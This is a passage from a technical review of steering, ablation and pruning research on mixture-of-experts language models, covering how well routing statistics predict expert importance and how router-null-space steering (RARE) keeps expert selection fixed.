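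Blocking randomly chosen experts may have no effect simply because those experts seldom run. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's models, each token uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a randomly chosen expert is idle on about 99% of tokens, and blocking it changes nothing on those tokens. Comparing the time expert with random experts therefore does not show that it has a more specific effect than another expert that runs just as often.

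The same problem affects SteerMoE's random control, because the risk difference selects experts that run often in at least one set of prompts. In gpt-oss-120b, the routers make 144 expert selections per token across all layers. Deactivating 100 random experts would displace about three of those selections. If the 100 chosen experts each ran on 30% of tokens, deactivating them would displace 30. The chosen set could then have a larger effect just because it disturbs the model more. Experts ranked by log-odds ratio may also run less often than those ranked by risk difference, which weakens the comparison between the two rankings for faithfulness.

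Chen and colleagues' comparison has this problem by design, because an expert exclusive to Swahili seldom runs on French text. The comparison shows that masking is selective, which is what a developer needs in practice. To show that the exclusive experts do something special for Swahili, the team would also have to mask shared experts that run as often on Swahili text as the exclusive ones do.

The comparison by te Lintelo and colleagues is the most informative, especially in Qwen3, because it keeps the number, size and depth of the changes constant. But experts differ in their routing margins, so the same change to a logit can alter many selections for one expert and few for another. A stricter control would use other experts in the same layers and adjust the changes until they altered the same number of selections.

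## Whether routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert

Most of the methods described so far choose experts using statistics on how often or how strongly the router uses them, such as SteerMoE's risk difference. Developers who prune models, permanently deleting experts to save memory, rely on similar statistics. They run sample text through the model, rank the experts by some measure of use, and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Steering and pruning both assume that statistics recorded while the model runs normally predict the effect of changing the model.

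### From an observation to an intervention

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims to separate observational from interventional evidence. Observations establish that a component and a behaviour occur together, for example that the router favours an expert on medical text. Interventions such as ablations support claims about how an edit changes a measured behaviour on average over a set of prompts, for example that removing the expert would harm medical answers.

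The step from one to the other can fail because use and effect are different quantities. Suppose that removing expert $e$ on token $t$ raises the loss by $\delta_e(t)$, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Over $T$ tokens, the total damage is roughly

$$D_e \approx T\, f_e\, \bar{\delta}_e$$

where $f_e$ is the share of tokens on which the expert runs and $\bar{\delta}_e$ is the average damage per use. Routing frequency measures only $f_e$. In an invented case, expert A runs on 20% of tokens and its removal costs 0.01 each time, while expert B runs on 1% of tokens and its removal costs 0.3. Over 1,000 tokens, removing A costs 2 in total and removing B costs 3, although the router uses A twenty times as often. The formula is itself an approximation, because it adds up separate removals and ignores how they affect one another.

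The linear classifier of te Lintelo and colleagues predicted political neutrality but produced almost useless masks. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) likewise found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that experts flagged by routing frequency were not reliable guides to effective steering directions.

### Testing four statistics token by token

Engmann and colleagues tested the assumption directly in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they calculated four statistics from the pruning literature: how often an expert runs, the average size of its activations, how much they vary, and its average routing weight when it runs. They counted a statistic as valid if, among the experts active on a token, a higher value for an expert predicted a larger rise in loss when that expert was removed.

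For each statistic they tested five layers in each model, which gives 60 combinations, and sampled 200 token positions for each combination. At each position they set the output of the highest-ranked active routed expert to zero, recorded the change in loss, restored the expert, and did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If a statistic is valid, removing the highest-ranked expert should reliably raise the loss more than removing the lowest-ranked one.

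They summarised the 200 differences with Cohen's $d$, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation. They also ran a paired t-test, which compares the mean difference with zero, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences and so depends less on a few extreme tokens. Because 20 tests per model would produce some false positives, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025.

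No statistic passed both tests in any of the 60 combinations, and $d$ was always below 0.23. As a control, Engmann and colleagues repeated the procedure with the routing weight on the individual token, which a developer cannot know before running the model on that token. This weight predicted importance in OLMoE's last layer ($d = 0.231$, $p = 0.0013$ in the t-test) but in no other layer or model. If the differences were normally distributed, the expert with the higher weight would have been the more important of the two on about 59% of tokens.

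The table summarises the published effect sizes. Each row covers 15 results, from five layers in each of three models.

| Statistic | Positive results | Average $d$ | Range of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the expert runs | 10 of 15 | 0.03 | −0.13 to 0.16 |
| Average size of its activations | 14 of 15 | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.16 |
| Variation in its activations | 12 of 15 | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
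| Average routing weight when it runs | 8 of 15 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.13 |
| Routing weight on the token itself (control) | 13 of 15 | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.23 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, which is what chance would produce. That description fits average routing weight, but activation size had a positive effect in all but one case. If its 15 results were independent, their average would be more than three standard errors above zero. Activation size therefore probably has a weak real effect, which a test with 200 pairs would usually miss. Such a test needs a true $d$ of about 0.27 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the corrected threshold.

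The control was meant to rule out this explanation by finding a signal with the same number of tokens. But its one significant result had a Wilcoxon $p$-value of 0.019, above the control's corrected threshold of 0.01. In the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, variation in activations had almost the same effect size ($d = 0.222$, $p = 0.002$ in the t-test), but Engmann and colleagues dismissed it as noise because its Wilcoxon $p$-value was 0.036, a rule that would also have excluded the control result. The audit is good evidence that these statistics poorly predict which expert matters on a given token, but weaker evidence that they carry no information.

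Engmann and colleagues do not conclude that the true effects are zero, because their 95% intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of each estimate. They removed one expert at one position and measured only the loss on WikiText. All three models have many experts per layer, so the result may not hold for a model with fewer, such as Mixtral.

The audit also offers a partial explanation for why routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert so poorly. In both OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with higher routing weights changed the residual stream more when they were removed, with a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.74 in Qwen's tested layers. The size of that change correlated much more weakly with the effect on the model's output scores, at 0.28 to 0.39 from layer 6 onwards and close to zero in the first layer. In OLMoE, this second correlation became strong only in the last layer.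 Routing weights therefore track how much an expert changes the residual stream, but later layers may make little use of that change.

### Losing several experts in one layer

The results are also weak because most single removals do little harm. The table gives fuller results from the OLMoE experiment described earlier, in which Engmann and colleagues removed the highest-weighted active experts from one layer. It shows the average rise in loss over 500 token positions, measured in nats (the unit of a natural logarithm).

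| Layer | 1 removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 nats in loss lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 8%, and a rise of 0.431 nats lowers it by about 35%. Removing one expert from the last layer did as much damage as removing seven from layer 9.

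Removing seven experts from the last layer lowered the log-probability of the correct token by at least 2.6 nats for the worst-affected 5% of tokens. A drop of that size divides the token's probability by 14. In the earlier layers, the corresponding drop reached 0.7 nats, which halves the probability.

Measurements in other models suggest that this tolerance does not come from active experts duplicating one another. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) compared the outputs of experts that run on the same token, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average absolute similarity was between 0.040 and 0.045 in Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. One expert's output is therefore a poor substitute for another's. For two outputs of equal length, substitution gives a smaller error than leaving the missing expert out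 only if their similarity exceeds 0.5.

A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B supported this. Abbasi and colleagues limited how many experts the model could load at each step and compared three ways of handling the missing ones. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 74.2% when the model left them out, 76.5% when each token used its next-preferred expert among those loaded, and 27.5% when the most similar loaded expert took over the missing expert's routing weight. If OLMoE's experts are as dissimilar as those in the other models, its early layers tolerate removals for some other reason. An early layer's whole output may matter little on most tokens, or later layers may compensate for its loss.

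### Removing experts for every token

Engmann and colleagues infer that pruning works because almost any expert can be removed from early layers, which makes most selection rules interchangeable. Experiments that prune whole models contradict this. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) used different rules to choose which experts to delete from Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the same number from every layer. They tested the pruned models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems on which the full model scores 96.4%.

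| Rule for keeping experts | 64 of 128 kept | 48 kept | 32 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Most frequently used | 66.3 | 19.3 | 1.4 |
| Largest average weighted output (REAP) | 94.7 | 91.9 | 76.1 |
| Best joint reconstruction of the layer's output | 95.5 | 93.5 | 83.5 |

REAP scores each expert by its routing weight times the norm of its output, averaged over the tokens on which the expert runs. The last rule chooses a set of experts that together reproduce the original layer's output as closely as possible. The choice of rule matters, but even ranking experts by frequency alone does far better than choosing them at random when half of the experts remain.

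The formula for total damage helps explain how this can be true alongside the audit. Pruning removes an expert from every token, so the damage grows with $f_e$, the share of tokens on which the expert runs. The audit compared only experts running on the same token, which takes $f_e$ out of the comparison. It tested whether frequently used experts matter more each time they run. Even if they don't, deleting one affects more tokens than deleting a rarely used expert.

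An expert's routing frequency is informative only about the kind of text on which it was measured. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in each layer of several models. They measured use either on C4, which is general web text, or on text that matched the test. The table shows percentage scores on EvalPlus (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics) for two of the models.

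| Model and test | Not pruned | Use measured on web text | Use measured on matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, programming | 34.1 | 0.0 | 34.1 |
| OLMoE, mathematics | 68.2 | 3.3 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, programming | 54.9 | 0.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 61.0 | 2.3 | 47.6 |

An expert that seems dispensable on web text can be essential for programming. When the target task is unknown, Liu and colleagues recommend ranking experts by the average length of their output vectors when they run, ignoring how often they are selected and their routing weights. This rule also produced the most similar rankings across web text, code and mathematics.

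Liu and colleagues also checked how much rerouting affects the ranking. Scoring experts only by the contribution lost when they are deleted identified nearly the same experts as scoring them by the full change in the layer's output, which includes the effects of rerouting. The overlap was mostly around 95% or more and never much below 85%. Part of this agreement is automatic, because both scores add up damage over tokens and so rise with how often an expert is used. Both scores also measure effects on the layer's output, which may differ from effects on the model's answers.

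Abbasi and colleagues made a stricter comparison by choosing experts afresh at each step of text generation and keeping the number of experts equal. When they ranked experts by summed routing weight, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 42.9% accuracy on seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose to 73.5% when they ranked experts by squared routing weight times the predicted squared length of the expert's output vector, and to 73.6% when they used the true lengths. Routing weight alone therefore misses much of what determines an expert's importance, but the size of an expert's weighted output is a useful guide when the effects of many removals accumulate.

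A score that works well for single experts can still mislead when a developer removes many at once. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for removing pairs of experts that both contribute strongly to the same tokens. When half of the experts were removed, this method had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods, compared with 2.42 for REAP. Pruning by routing frequency came last in 43 of all 54 conditions. The penalty multiplies the lengths of two experts' outputs and ignores their directions. Since these outputs are nearly perpendicular, the method's advantage may come less from preserving cooperation between particular experts than from limiting how much expert output any one token loses.

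How many experts can be removed without hurting performance is also unsettled. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that gpt-oss can lose about half of its experts before its scores fall below those of the full model, with a similar pattern across subjects. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, pruned gpt-oss and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and found that performance dropped by more than 10% even when they kept the most-used 75% of experts. They conclude that rarely used experts hold knowledge the model needs. The two experiments used different tests and different text for choosing experts, and Liu and colleagues' results show that the choice of text can matter a lot.

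### A few experts that serve every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that the model was much more fragile when they removed experts with consistently high routing weights. They grouped the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into nine subject areas. In each layer, they recorded the router's probabilities at the last token of every question and ranked the experts by their average probability in each area.

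Wang and colleagues selected as candidates the experts that ranked in the top $k$ in at least eight of the nine areas. They kept each candidate unless another had both a better average rank and a rank that varied less across areas, and they call the remaining experts a Standing Committee. In OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, committees had one to five experts per layer and received up to 70.5% of the total routing weight.

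To test whether the committees matter, they suppressed the members' routing weights in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and reran the MMLU questions. They tested 11 layers. The table shows six of them, with each committee's size and share of the routing weight.

| Layer masked | Experts masked | Share of routing weight | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
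| None | – | – | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 35% | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 4 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 24% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 19 | 4 | 71% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 21 | 1 | 22% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 26 | 2 | 35% | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Across all 11 layers, the share of correct answers fell to between 0.03 and 0.19. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the committee is functionally important. But they acknowledge that they did not mask random experts or other experts used equally often, so the damage might not be specific to the committee.

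The pattern of damage is a further reason for caution. The damage grew steadily with depth and bore little relation to the number of experts masked or their share of the routing weight. Masking one expert in layer 21 did more harm than masking four in layer 3. With layer 26 masked, the model answered 62% of the questions. Guessing among four options on those would have gotten about 15% of all questions right, but the model got only 3% right. Lost knowledge alone does not explain a score so far below chance. The mask may have disrupted the form of the answers, so that the scoring counted malformed text as wrong.

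The committees may also depend on the format of the test. MMLU questions share a layout, so the last token before the answer may have a similar function in every subject. An expert can dominate that position and still receive an ordinary share of all tokens, as load balancing encourages. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, they again found small committees. But in the 14 layers with published results for both datasets, only 8 of the 32 experts in the MMLU committees were also in the web-text committees.

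### Why the two studies disagree

Removing seven active experts from one layer of OLMoE usually changed little, but masking a single expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite seemed to ruin the model's answers. These results come from different interventions as well as different models.

Engmann and colleagues changed one token and measured the prediction at the same position, so the earlier text remained intact. Masking experts throughout the question alters every token that the router would have sent to one of them. Attention then carries the altered vectors to later tokens, and the damage can accumulate before the model answers.

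Zeroing an expert also leaves the weights of the others unchanged, whereas Wang and colleagues rescaled them. If a committee that receives 70.5% of the routing weight is removed, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one multiplies them by 3.4. Ali and colleagues showed on OLMoE that rescaling can itself do harm when a model was not trained with rescaled weights. Some of the damage might therefore come from the larger weights on the remaining experts.

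The measures also differ. Average loss weights every token equally, and most tokens in an encyclopedia article are easy to predict from context, whereas a multiple-choice answer can depend on a single token. An intervention that badly worsens predictions for one token in twenty may barely change the average loss but still make many answers wrong if those tokens include the ones that determine the answers. Wang and colleagues also selected experts by their weight at the end of the question, where the answer begins.

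Researchers could separate these explanations by applying both interventions to the same experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, first on one token and then on all tokens, with and without rescaling. They would also need to mask other experts that run equally often at the end of the question.

### A statistic that did predict an intervention

Routing statistics can predict the effect of an intervention when they compare cases where the behaviour occurs with cases where it does not. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* does this for factual questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. For each question, the researchers looked for experts with higher routing weights in the languages where the answer was correct. They first excluded about 5% of experts as generalists and subtracted each language's average weights,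 so that an expert would not qualify just because it was active in a particular language.

For each question, the researchers selected at most 25 experts that passed a statistical test and exceeded a minimum difference in weight. They then deactivated those experts together, using SteerMoE's rule, and asked the question again in every language. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong.

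| Experts deactivated | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those selected for the question | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Those selected for a different question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Random experts, same number | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The second row is the more informative control because the same procedure selected its experts. Its low figures show that the procedure does not simply find experts that all factual answers depend on. The control is not fully matched, however, because experts chosen for one question may rarely run on another. The researchers also selected and tested experts on the same questions, so the results do not show that an expert found with one wording or set of languages would control the answer in another.

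Answers that remain correct after deactivation may still normally depend on the selected experts. Deactivating experts also turned 3.9% of wrong answers into correct ones in GLM-4.5-Air and 3.4% in Qwen3. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes reaches an answer by a different route when its usual one is blocked. If it also preserves some correct answers this way, ablation would understate the role of the experts that normally produce them. Answers that were correct in more than 80% of languages were markedly harder to disrupt.

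The researchers also tried promoting the selected experts by raising their router logits in all languages, but this did not improve the answers. They suggest that the experts depend on information from earlier layers, which promotion does not supply. So a statistic that predicts the effect of removing an expert may not predict the effect of promoting it.

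## Steering hidden states while keeping the routing fixed

A developer can steer an MoE model by changing the information its experts receive, rather than which experts run. Researchers often steer dense models by editing the hidden state, the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recommend the same approach for MoE models, provided that the edit does not disturb the routing. In their view, the router chooses experts mainly by what a prompt is about, and the same experts can produce different behaviours depending on the vectors they receive.

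### How a steering vector changes the routing

A steering vector is usually a difference between two averages. As *VIAS* (2026) describes the method, a researcher records hidden states on responses that show a behaviour and on responses that do not, and subtracts the second mean from the first. The model then adds the result at a chosen layer at every step of generation:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

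Here $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In an MoE model, the routers also read the edited vector. Let $a$ be the lowest-ranked selected expert on a token, with routing margin $m$, and $b$ the best unselected one. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their rows in the router matrix, they change places when

$$\alpha\,(w_b - w_a)\cdot v > m$$

The residual stream carries the vector forward, so it can also change the routing in every later layer. Tokens then pass through experts that were not running when the researcher recorded the averages. Zhang and colleagues call this routing drift. In Mixtral, they measured the cosine distance between the router logits with and without steering, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. It was 0.04 at layer 17 and 0.12 at layer 27.

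It is unclear how often drift prevents steering. Marbut and colleagues changed refusal behaviour in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE with ordinary difference-of-means vectors and no routing correction. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that persona vectors added to the output of certain attention layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B clearly strengthened the intended traits. In *Persona Matters* (2026), persona steering significantly changed the quality of gpt-oss-20b's answers in 7 of 14 conditions. The number of layers edited may be one reason for the difference. Marbut and colleagues searched for the best single layer, while Zhang and colleagues edited 20 of Mixtral's 32 layers.

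### The routing probes

Zhang and colleagues based their method on tests of what makes routing change. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of routing probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r), \qquad r = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They averaged the JS divergence over tokens and layers.

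In one test, they made a second version of each programming task and Cherokee–English translation task by adding a fixed prefix that induces a refusal. They compared the routing of the two versions only on the tokens of the original request.

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Same task, with and without the refusal prefix | 0.010 and 0.035 |
| Programming and translation, both with the prefix | 0.338 |
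| Programming and translation, both without it | 0.415 |

The first row has one value for each task. (The main text appears to give 0.035 for programming and 0.010 for translation, but the appendix gives the reverse.) Changing the task moved the routing about 10 to 40 times as far as changing the response mode.

Another test compared a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request, with refusals of different requests as a control. The divergence was 0.014 for the same request and 0.349 for the control in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 0.043 and 0.247 in gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3, the difference looks smaller when measured by the number of shared experts. Of the eight most-used experts in each layer, the two answers to the same request shared 7.2 on average, and refusals of different requests shared 6.7.

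### Removing what the router can read

RARE (router-agnostic representation engineering) removes the part of a steering vector that affects the router. The router computes its logits as $z = W_r x$, so adding $\delta$ to its input leaves every logit the same if $W_r\,\delta = 0$, meaning that $\delta$ is in the null space of $W_r$.

To project a vector onto the null space, let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $W_r$. The projection is

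$$\Pi = I - QQ^{\top}, \qquad x' = x + \Pi u$$

where $u$ is the original steering vector. Every row of $W_r$ is a combination of the columns of $Q$, so $W_r QQ^{\top} = W_r$ and therefore $W_r \Pi = 0$. The router's logits are unchanged, but the selected experts receive a different input.

For example, suppose a router has two experts, a three-coordinate input and $k=1$. Its rows are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. For the input $(2, 1.5, 0)$, the logits are 2 and 1.5, so expert 1 runs. Adding the steering vector $(-1, 0.5, 2)$ changes the logits to 1 and 2, so expert 2 runs. Projecting out the router's rows reduces the steering vector to $(0,0,2)$. Adding this reduced vector to the original input leaves the logits at 2 and 1.5, and expert 1 processes $(2, 1.5, 2)$.

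This guarantee applies to the vector that the router reads. Many models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before the router, and a vector added before that step also changes the scaling factor. Even if the projection accounts for the rescaling layer's fixed weights, this change multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps the experts in the same order but changes their routing weights.

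### How much room the null space leaves

A router with $E$ experts and an input of $d$ coordinates has a null space of at least $d - E$ dimensions. Ye and colleagues used the same split to study what routing depends on, and they list the sizes of several models.

| Model | Coordinates | Experts per layer | Minimum null-space dimensions | Share of all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 2,848 | 98.9% |
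| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3,968 | 96.9% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 1,984 | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 1,920 | 93.8% |

The null space vanishes when the router has $d$ linearly independent rows, which requires at least as many experts as coordinates. Qwen3's hidden state has 2,048 coordinates, so its router would need at least 2,048 experts per layer, 16 times as many as it has.

The condition $W_r\,\delta = 0$ is also stricter than necessary. Routing depends only on the differences between logits, so any $\delta$ for which all entries of $W_r\,\delta$ are equal leaves it unchanged. If the rows of $W_r$ are linearly independent, this adds one dimension to the space of allowed $\delta$.

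Projecting a steering vector onto the router's null space can remove much of the vector even when the null space is large. In Qwen3, a random direction would keep 94% of its squared length on average, but steering vectors are not random. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the coordinates where hidden states are largest, with an average correlation of about 0.6. A steering vector concentrated on those coordinates could lose much more of its squared length than a random direction would.

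### Correcting drift in later layers

Projection at one layer does not keep routing fixed at the next, because the next router has a different matrix and receives a vector that experts and attention have changed. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the top-ranked expert in the next layer. The classifiers were about 65% to 75% accurate when given the part of the hidden state that does not affect the current router, but only about 35% accurate when given the part that does. A change that has no effect on one router is therefore likely to affect the next.

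To correct this, RARE also runs the unedited model and stores its router inputs $x^0$. At each protected layer, it replaces the steered input $x'$ with

$$\tilde{x} = x^0 + \Pi\,(x' - x^0)$$

Because $W_r \Pi = 0$, the router logits equal those of the unedited run, while the part of the steering edit that doesn't affect them is kept. In 12 of Mixtral's last 16 layers, the full procedure reduced the cosine distance between steered and unsteered router logits to below 0.00001. The largest distance in the other four was 0.004.

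The correction requires a second run of the model. Zhang and colleagues edited the 30 layers of Qwen3 where the two kinds of example differed most, and protected the 37 layers where router logits differed most. At protected layers, the method cannot use an expert that the unedited model would not have used, even if that expert would help.

### Effects on truthfulness and facts

Zhang and colleagues tested RARE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. They built vectors from correct and incorrect answers to 200 questions and tested the vectors on 200 others. A model succeeded on a question if it gave the true answer a higher probability than every false one.

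They also used 200 records from CounterFact, which tests whether an edit can replace a fact. For each record, they built a vector from five rewordings of a statement, each completed once with the original answer and once with a false one. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the model ranks the false answer above the original after the edit. Locality is the share in which it still ranks the original answer higher on a neighbouring fact. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still place the Louvre in Paris.

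The table gives averages over six MoE models, in percent. RepE is an existing steering method that does not preserve routing. The last five rows use RARE's routing protection and differ only in how they calculate the steering vector.

| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 41.0 | 16.8 | 85.0 |
| RepE | 42.2 | 28.8 | 68.8 |
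| Difference of means | 46.5 | 80.4 | 13.8 |
| Difference of means within the main directions of variation | 43.8 | 72.9 | 10.8 |
| Direction of a linear classifier | 51.5 | 87.3 | 24.9 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 55.8 | 94.8 | 39.5 |
| AffineGaussian | 58.6 | 96.3 | 22.9 |

LDA reduces the weight of directions in which examples of the same kind vary a lot. AffineGaussian uses the covariance matrices $\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ of the two sets of examples to reshape the difference of means:

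$$u \propto (\Sigma^{+} + \rho I)^{1/2}\,(\Sigma^{-} + \rho I)^{-1/2}\,(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

The small constant $\rho$ keeps the calculation stable. With this vector, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by between 12.5 and 23.5 points in every model.

The table does not show how much of the gain comes from preserving the routing, because RepE also calculates its vector differently. With routing protected, TruthfulQA accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 58.6% depending on the vector, and the lowest score was only 1.6 points above RepE's. Zhang and colleagues compared the same vector with and without routing protection only in experiments on refusal, where protection helped in all six models. Running that comparison on TruthfulQA would show whether the benefit extends to truthfulness.

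The fact edits had severe side effects. With AffineGaussian, the models preferred the false answer on 77% of neighbouring facts. The vector therefore seems to promote the new answer across related prompts more than it replaces one fact. LDA had almost the same efficacy and preserved more neighbouring facts, but it still failed on 60% of the neighbouring facts tested.

*MoEEdit* (2026) uses a different null space for this problem. It edits the experts' weights and projects each edit so that the edited expert's output stays almost the same on a chosen set of prompts. This directly protects the facts covered by those prompts, whereas RARE protects only the routing.

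RARE may also reduce general ability. In the refusal experiments, it lowered average accuracy on a 228-question sample of MMLU from 77.8% to 67.8%. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the measurement for truthfulness or fact editing.

### Whether routing follows content or behaviour

The probes show that routing differs more between tasks than between response modes, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out experts associated with a behaviour. The divergence is an average over all layers and tokens, so a large change in two or three layers would barely raise it. SteerMoE made gpt-oss-120b more faithful to documents by changing only 2% of its experts.

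The comparison between tasks is also uneven, because routing with and without the prefix is compared on the same tokens, whereas a Python problem and a Cherokee sentence share few tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that a linear router has to give similar logits to similar hidden states. Routing may therefore have changed little because the prefix changed the hidden states little. A fairer test would compare the change in routing with the change in hidden states.

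Routing on a prompt can also be a poor predictor of routing during the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as explaining the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model's expert use was nearly identical while it processed the two prompts in a pair, but for some pairs it diverged sharply once generation began. This objection applies to the prefix test but not to the comparison of refusals and compliant answers, which measured routing on the answers.

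*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) found that routing distinguishes between behaviours within the same problem. GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence or clause of Qwen3-30B-A3B's mathematical reasoning as one of six behaviours, including planning, carrying out a step and checking earlier work. A linear classifier then predicted each token's label from its router logits in a single layer. Its F1, averaged over the six behaviours, was 0.61, compared with 0.66 for a classifier that used the full hidden state and 0.10 for always guessing the most common behaviour.

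Wording explains part of this result, since a plan often begins with "Let's". But for whole segments, router logits scored 0.71, compared with 0.57 for word frequencies. Experts associated with a behaviour in one dataset also helped identify it in others, across mathematics, code, science and general knowledge.

The same team used SteerMoE's rule to deactivate experts associated with planning. Across four models and four benchmarks, this shortened the output by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Deactivating the same number of random experts lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs. The random experts were not matched to the planning experts for how often they run, but a general disturbance does not easily explain why the two interventions had opposite effects.

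A set of experts does not necessarily control the behaviour it is associated with. On 100 mathematics problems, suppressing the planning experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B shortened the output by 22%, but suppressing the experts associated with checking lengthened it by 5%. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng explain that each new round of checking begins with a plan, and suppressing planning experts makes the model more likely to plan to finish.

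Athmaram and colleagues found that routing affected the form of the text more than its topic, which fits poorly with the idea that the router affects only content. In their clock-time experiment, the share of digits in Qwen3's output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for random experts. Forcing neutral prompts onto the experts for money made money words 3.6 times as likely as with random experts, but the model did not write more of them.

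Part of the difference may come from how earlier generated tokens affect later ones. Steering only the first token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%, presumably because each digit makes another more likely. A word about money may not make another more likely in this way.

The damage from routing drift is also evidence that routing affects behaviour, but it does not show that routing carries the target behaviour, because sending tokens to unsuitable experts could disrupt almost any behaviour. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence* (2026) tested the role of routing in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B by adding the part of a change in layer output that came from routing. Adding this part had a real but limited effect, and random changes of the same size accounted for most of it.

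*RouteVerify* (2026) found that when models judged a reasoning step, replacing the routing at every layer with routing recorded on another step changed their judgments by more than the size of the disturbance could explain. The result did not establish that the judgments followed the correctness of the other step.

The original routing is not necessarily the best one to preserve. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the results of Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics by retraining only the final layer's router. They conclude that some failures come from poor allocation of tokens to experts. Holding the routing fixed would preserve those failures.

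### An experiment that would separate the readings

Both sides of this disagreement need prompts that separate content from behaviour. SteerMoE's faithfulness pairs do not separate them, because only one prompt in each pair contains a document. It would be better to give the model the same altered document and question many times, then compare the answers that follow the document with those that do not. Researchers could build both the steering vector and the list of experts from these answers.

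They could then vary the hidden states and the routing separately. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) uses this kind of design to study compressed models, and the design can be adapted to steering.

| Steering vector | Routing | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Original | Normal behaviour |
| Present | Free to change | Ordinary steering |
| Present | Held at the original | The vector's effect through the original experts |
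| Absent | Copied from the steered run | The effect of the changed routing alone |

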